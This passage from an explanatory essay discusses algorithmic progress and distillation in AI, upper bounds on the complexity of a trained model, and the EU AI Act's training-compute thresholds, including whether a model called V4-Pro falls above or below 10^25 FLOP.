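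Part of this progress may come from building larger models rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, and to a better balance between parameters and training text. Both changes help more at larger scales, so the efficiency gain from a new method depends on the size of the model as well as the year. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

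Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. Its size is an upper bound on the storage needed for that performance, because the finished model works without the large one. The corresponding bound on computation must also include the training of the large model.

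New models can only lower these upper bounds, which happens when a smaller model matches a larger one's score. A larger model with a higher score doesn't show that the extra size was necessary, and the failure of existing small models doesn't set a minimum either. In September 2023 the French company Mistral released a model with about 7 billion parameters that was among the best of its size. Four months later a Chinese model, MiniCPM, matched its scores with 2.4 billion.

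### The complexity in the text

A critic can object that the code is short only because the complexity is in the training text. On this view, people did the thinking and wrote it down, and the program copies the results. The small program trained on names supports part of this objection. Karpathy points out that the same code learns to produce city names or short poems if it is given a file of those instead, so what the model learns evidently comes from the file.

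The objection is correct about the trained system, and it is a good reason never to quote the length of the code alone. How far it applies to an estimate of the initial design depends on what counts as experience. Chabris asked about a machine that can learn from experience, and training text could count as experience, since a child also gets language, arithmetic and most facts from other people. But by a common estimate, a child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. V4-Pro's training text is some 250,000 times as long and includes millions of worked solutions and explanations. A short design that needs this much text doesn't show that an equally short design could learn from a child's experience. The upper bound on the design therefore holds only for a machine that gets a comparable body of text, just as the bound from the genome assumes surroundings as rich as a child's.

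Adding the text to the design gives an upper bound on the trained network's complexity, because the code, text and random seed together are enough to reproduce the network. But their combined length is about 130 terabytes, so this bound is much looser than the 3.2 terabytes of parameters.

Another critic may deny that V4-Pro is intelligent at all, and so reject its size as a bound on intelligence. The four figures can't change this critic's mind. The critic can still accept the conditional bound for every task the model performs, which leaves the disagreement about what the model lacks. If the critic can't name anything, there is no larger machine to estimate. A critic who names something, such as lasting memory, has started to define intelligence, and someone can then ask how much longer a program with lasting memory has to be.

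### Computation as a legal threshold

Lawmakers also have to decide which systems are general or powerful without an agreed definition of either. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, which it describes as showing "significant generality" and handling a wide range of tasks competently. Neither phrase gives a cut-off, so the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines added an indicative threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training computation for models that can generate language, or images or video from text.

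The Act itself has a higher threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Computation is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, but can test abilities only once the model exists.

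Neither threshold alone settles how a model is classified. Under the guidelines, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose. A developer whose model is above the higher threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing such a risk after considering factors such as its test results and number of users. Difficult cases therefore still require the judgement about generality and risk that the thresholds were supposed to replace.

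A rough estimate can't settle which side of the higher threshold V4-Pro is on. Its estimated 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is 3% below the threshold, but the estimate leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another. That came to about 2% in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, though it can be a larger share when the texts are long. The estimate also leaves out the later training on conversations and scored answers, which counts under the guidelines. V4-Flash's main training run comes to about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well below the threshold, based on 13 billion active parameters and *DeepSeek V4*'s figure of more than 32 trillion tokens.

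Falling compute requirements weaken both thresholds. If the requirements fall threefold a year, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the Act came into force would take about 10<sup>24</sup> two years later. If they fall tenfold a year, it would take 10<sup>23</sup>, the level at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about hardware. At a threefold yearly improvement, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

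How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so an ability that many cheap models share may no longer qualify, and those models may belong below the threshold. But if an ability is dangerous in itself, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the risk grows as more people can afford it. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. It would have to keep raising the threshold to single out the most advanced models as companies use more computation, but keep lowering it to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability.
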